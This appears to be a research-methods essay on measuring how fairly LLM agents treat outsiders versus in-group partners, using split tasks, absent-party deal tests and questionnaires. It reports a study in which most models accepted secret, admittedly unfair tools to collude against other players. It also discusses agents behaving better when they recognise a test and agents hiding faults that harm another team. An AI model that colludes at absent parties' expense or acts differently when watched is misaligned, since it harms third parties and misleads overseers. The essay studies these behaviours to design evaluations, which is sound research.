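Rewording a moral question can produce contradictory answers. In *Incoherent by Design?*, Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2026) asked three fairly small open models about the same scenario in three ways, while holding the ethical theory constant. They turned the answers into logical statements and compared them in pairs. The share of contradictory pairs ranged from almost none to 78 percent. Some of the rewordings introduced slightly different moral tensions, so a model could reasonably have answered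 them differently. Every wording of a split task should therefore keep the same recipients, sums and costs.

More wordings are usually worth more than more repetitions. Suppose an agent's average score varies between wordings with a standard deviation of 10 points, and its answers to any one wording vary with a standard deviation of 20. Then

standard error = √(10² / number of wordings + 20² / total number of answers)

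| Wordings | Answers per wording | Standard error of the score |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 50 | 5.2 |
| 4 | 500 | 5.0 |
| 16 | 50 | 2.6 |

Using four times as many wordings halves the error, while collecting ten times as many answers to the same four wordings hardly reduces it. The tester should count refusals separately and report the average for each wording, the lowest and highest of these averages, and how often the agent gave everything to one side.

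### Two numbers for each agent

A single score is not enough in the stake version. Two hypothetical agents each divide ten points among a partner from their own group, a stranger and themselves.

| | To the partner | To the stranger | Kept | Universalism score | Amount given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 6 | 2 | 2 | 25 | 8 |
| Agent B | 1 | 1 | 8 | 50 | 2 |

Agent A gives the stranger 2 of the 8 points it gives away, so it scores 25. Agent B gives the stranger 1 of 2, so it scores 50. The score measures whether an agent treats outsiders worse than insiders, but not how much it helps them. B treats its two recipients equally, but an outsider who only wants help would do better with A, which gives the stranger twice as many points.

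Readers can see both facts only if the tester reports the score together with the amount given. Reporting both numbers is a proposal; Chen instead reports the gap between the two recipients, which mixes the score with the amount. In the bystander version, the agent always gives away all ten points, so only the score can vary.

If points have diminishing value to everyone, as in the logarithmic formula, each altruism weight equals the gift divided by the amount kept. A's weights are 3 for the partner and 1 for the stranger, while B's are 0.125 for both. On this reading, A cares about the stranger as much as about itself, and about its partner three times as much.

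An agent that gives nothing away has no score, so the tester should report how often this happens. The tester can average the remaining decisions in two ways. If an agent gives 4 points to each recipient in one decision, then 1 to the partner and 0 to the stranger in the next, its scores are 50 and 0, with a mean of 25. But the stranger received 4 of the 9 points given away, or 44 percent. Before seeing the data, the tester should choose whether to use the mean score, which describes a typical decision, or the share of all points, which shows where the points went.

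### Deals at an absent party's expense

AI agents that work together well may have many opportunities to gain by making someone outside the deal worse off. For instance, two sellers' agents could agree on a higher price for a buyer who isn't there. None of the human tasks described earlier gives two partners this kind of opportunity.

In the proposed test, an agent and its partner can accept a deal that gives each of them 2 points and takes points from an absent third party who has no say. The tester varies the size of the loss and whether the third party is another member of the agent's group or a stranger. Each offer comes in a fresh conversation so that the agent can't adjust its answer to match earlier ones.

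Under linear valuation, in which every point counts as much as the last, the agent should accept as long as

2 + 2p ≥ w × loss

where p is its altruism weight on the partner and w is its weight on the victim. If the agent values the partner's gain as much as its own, p is 1 and the deal is worth 4. Suppose it refuses once the loss exceeds 4 for an in-group victim, or 12 for a stranger. Its weights are then 4/4 = 1 for the group member and 4/12 = 1/3 for the stranger. At a loss of 12, the agent will still accept a deal that leaves the three parties 8 points worse off in total.

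The value of p is a guess, but the comparison between victims doesn't depend on it. If p were 0.5, the deal would be worth 3 to the agent and the weights would be 0.75 and 0.25, so the stranger would still count a third as much as the group member. This ratio converts to a universalism score of 100 × (1/3) / (1 + 1/3) = 25, the same as agent A's. An agent that scores 50 in the splits but 25 here may be halving gifts out of habit while giving strangers less weight.

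The ratio depends on points having linear value. If each victim starts with 20 points and points have logarithmic value, losing 12 hurts about four times as much as losing 4, rather than three times. The same refusals would then imply that the stranger counts only about 0.24 times as much as the group member. The tester can avoid this problem by fixing the loss at 24 points and varying its probability. With linear values, the agent in the example would refuse once the risk exceeded one in six for the group member or one in two for the stranger. These probabilities are also in a ratio of one to three, which gives the right ratio of weights however the value of points declines, provided the agent weighs probabilities sensibly.

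In *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*, Zeng and Rudzicz (2026) offered agents a private channel or a secret strategic hint in two four-player games, one about bluffing at cards and the other about harvesting apples beside a river that needs cleaning. They told the agents that the tool was secret and unfair to the other players. An agent that accepted had to choose a partner, who also had to agree. Ten of the twelve models accepted both tools at least 98 percent of the time, while the other two, Qwen2.5-72B and Claude Sonnet 4.5, always refused.

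Those two refusals depended on the wording. When the offer no longer mentioned unfairness, Qwen accepted the channel 58 percent of the time and the hint 90 percent of the time, while Claude accepted the channel 100 percent of the time and the hint 49 percent. Zeng and Rudzicz conclude that a model that refuses an offer described as unfair does not necessarily refuse the capability itself. That is right, but the neutral wording also left out a reason to refuse, and a model might not have worked out that the other players would lose. In the absent-party test, every wording should state the loss in points, so that only the tone changes.

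Their experiment suggests three further precautions:

- The tester should include a deal with no victim. Qwen accepted tools that were openly available to every player, but Claude refused those as well, so Claude's refusals do not show that it was protecting the other players.
- The tester should count what the agent accepts, even if the deal falls through. GPT-4.1 accepted every secret hint but chose Claude as its partner 97 percent of the time. Claude turned it down, so only 3 percent of the alliances took effect.
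- The tester should run the offers with and without an instruction to maximise points. Removing it cut GPT-4.1's acceptance of the hint from 100 to 14 percent, though it still always accepted the channel.

Zeng and Rudzicz did not vary the size of the loss, so they reported acceptance rates but no weights. Real agents will also be less consistent than the one in the example, sometimes refusing a loss of 4 and accepting one of 8, so the threshold can be the loss at which an agent accepts half the time. If acceptance doesn't fall as the loss grows, there is no threshold and the tester should not calculate a weight. An agent that accepts the harmless deal but refuses to take even one point from anyone treats insiders and strangers alike, and its refusals probably follow a rule against harming third parties.

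### Stated values and human questionnaires

Models can overstate their own altruism, which is a reason to run these tasks even though asking an agent about its values would take much less work. In Andric's main experiment, 24 models rated their own altruism and then made choices in 17 scenarios, such as whether to relax or help a neighbour move. On average, they rated themselves at 77.5 percent of the maximum but chose the altruistic option only 65.6 percent of the time. Grok 4 Fast had the widest gap, at 89 percent against 56.

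The two percentages measure different things. One comes from a seven-point scale and the other depends on how demanding the scenarios are, so harder scenarios would widen the gap without any change in the models. The correlation between the models' self-reported altruism and how often they chose altruistically is more useful. It was 0.36, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about −0.04 to 0.66, so the study can't rule out either no link or a fairly strong one. The prompts also asked the models to advise a friend, and a model's advice may differ from what it does when it controls the money.

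Jung and colleagues compared models' questionnaire scores with their behaviour in more realistic tasks: writing reference letters, recommending neighbourhoods to people moving house, and giving advice on moral dilemmas. For all three questionnaires, the scores had a weak positive or a negative correlation with behaviour. Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, had a low sexism score but filled its letters for women with words such as "warm". The comparison covers 16 models, and a correlation in a sample of that size has to reach about 0.5 to be statistically significant, so the results are better evidence that the questionnaires are unproven than that they are misleading.

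The sexism and racism scores correlated with each other at 0.47, much as they do in people. This agreement may only show that a model answers similar questions in a similar way, so it does not establish that both questionnaires are valid.

A deeper problem is that a questionnaire's structure may not carry over from people to models. Enke's index, for example, works only if the foundations divide into two groups. Several studies reviewed by Ye and colleagues found that models' answers did not group into the same traits or values as people's answers to the same tests. Some models agreed with both a statement and its opposite. A score built from such answers has no clear meaning, even if the model gives them consistently.

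It is also unclear what would count as a sample of respondents. To test structure, researchers need many respondents who differ from one another, so they often have one model play hundreds of characters. The result depends on the characters, and may reflect how well the model plays them rather than how it behaves by default.

Models may still distinguish the moral foundations internally. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (Yu, Yi and colleagues, 2026) studied activations, the numbers a model computes as it processes text, in 14 open models. It found a separate pattern for each of the five foundations, and strengthening a pattern predictably shifted the model's moral answers. But a model can have a clear concept of loyalty without giving it much weight, just as an atheist can understand piety. These results don't show that a questionnaire measures that weight.

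A questionnaire score should not count towards either of the two numbers until someone shows that the questionnaire predicts how an agent divides resources. A tester can still use a questionnaire to find agents whose answers don't match their behavior.

### Agents that recognise the test

An agent that recognises a fairness test may behave better than usual. Ye and colleagues write that models have probably seen many standard test questions during training and tend to give socially acceptable answers. Some avoid endorsing values such as hedonism when asked directly, but reveal them when asked indirectly. Either problem could raise a universalism score, though neither proves that a model knew it was taking a test. Naming the original study also changed how often gpt-oss-120B refused to divide resources, as described in the previous section.

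The tester could present the same choice in three ways: as an announced experiment, as a game with no explanation, and as a routine decision about who gets some spare computing credits. If an agent scores 50 in the experiment but 20 in the routine decision, the first score is a poor guide to its everyday conduct. In this proposed comparison, the routine version should say that both recipients need the credits equally, because a workplace gives an agent ordinary reasons to favour its team, such as a shared deadline. The agent may still recognise the routine version as a test, in which case a high score in all three would prove little.

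### Predicting how agents treat outsiders

The most useful check would be to test whether agents with low scores later treat outsiders worse. A brief search found no study linking scores to such conduct.

Kumar and colleagues come closest, but they studied how well agents work with their own team. They had 41 open models play six cooperation games, then measured the accuracy, quality and completeness of scientific reports produced by teams of the same models. Models that put more effort into a coordination game wrote more accurate reports, and the links between games and reports remained after controls for general ability and other factors. This suggests that simple games can predict more realistic work. But a good teammate may still be bad for outsiders, and agents that coordinate well are also better able to collude.

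One of their games can't distinguish agents that care equally about everyone from agents that favor their own group, though it looks like a test of universalism. Each agent divides ten tokens among itself, a pool for its own group of five, and a pool for all ten players. A token in the group pool is worth 2 tokens to the group, while a token in the common pool is worth only 1.5 to all ten players combined. An agent that cares equally about all ten should therefore choose the group pool, just as an agent that favors its own group would.

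Raising the common pool's multiplier from 1.5 to 3 would fix this. Each token in the common pool would then bring 1.5 to each group of five. If the agent gives everyone in its own group a weight of 1, itself included, and outsiders a weight of w, it should prefer the common pool when

1.5 + 1.5w > 2

which means when w is above 1/3. Other multipliers would move this cutoff, so a series of such games would show roughly how much weight the agent puts on outsiders.

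To test whether the scores predict behavior, researchers could first score a range of models with the splits and the absent-party test. They would then have the same models work in teams for two operators that share a computing budget, and record how often each agent takes credits the other team needs or hides a fault that will harm that team. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.5, they would need about 29 independent models, or about 85 for a correlation of 0.3. Models from the same company are not fully independent, so the real number would be higher.

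They should also include the amount given as a second predictor. Otherwise, an agent that rarely helps anyone could appear to confirm that a low universalism score predicts bad treatment of outsiders, even though it would have treated its own team just as badly.
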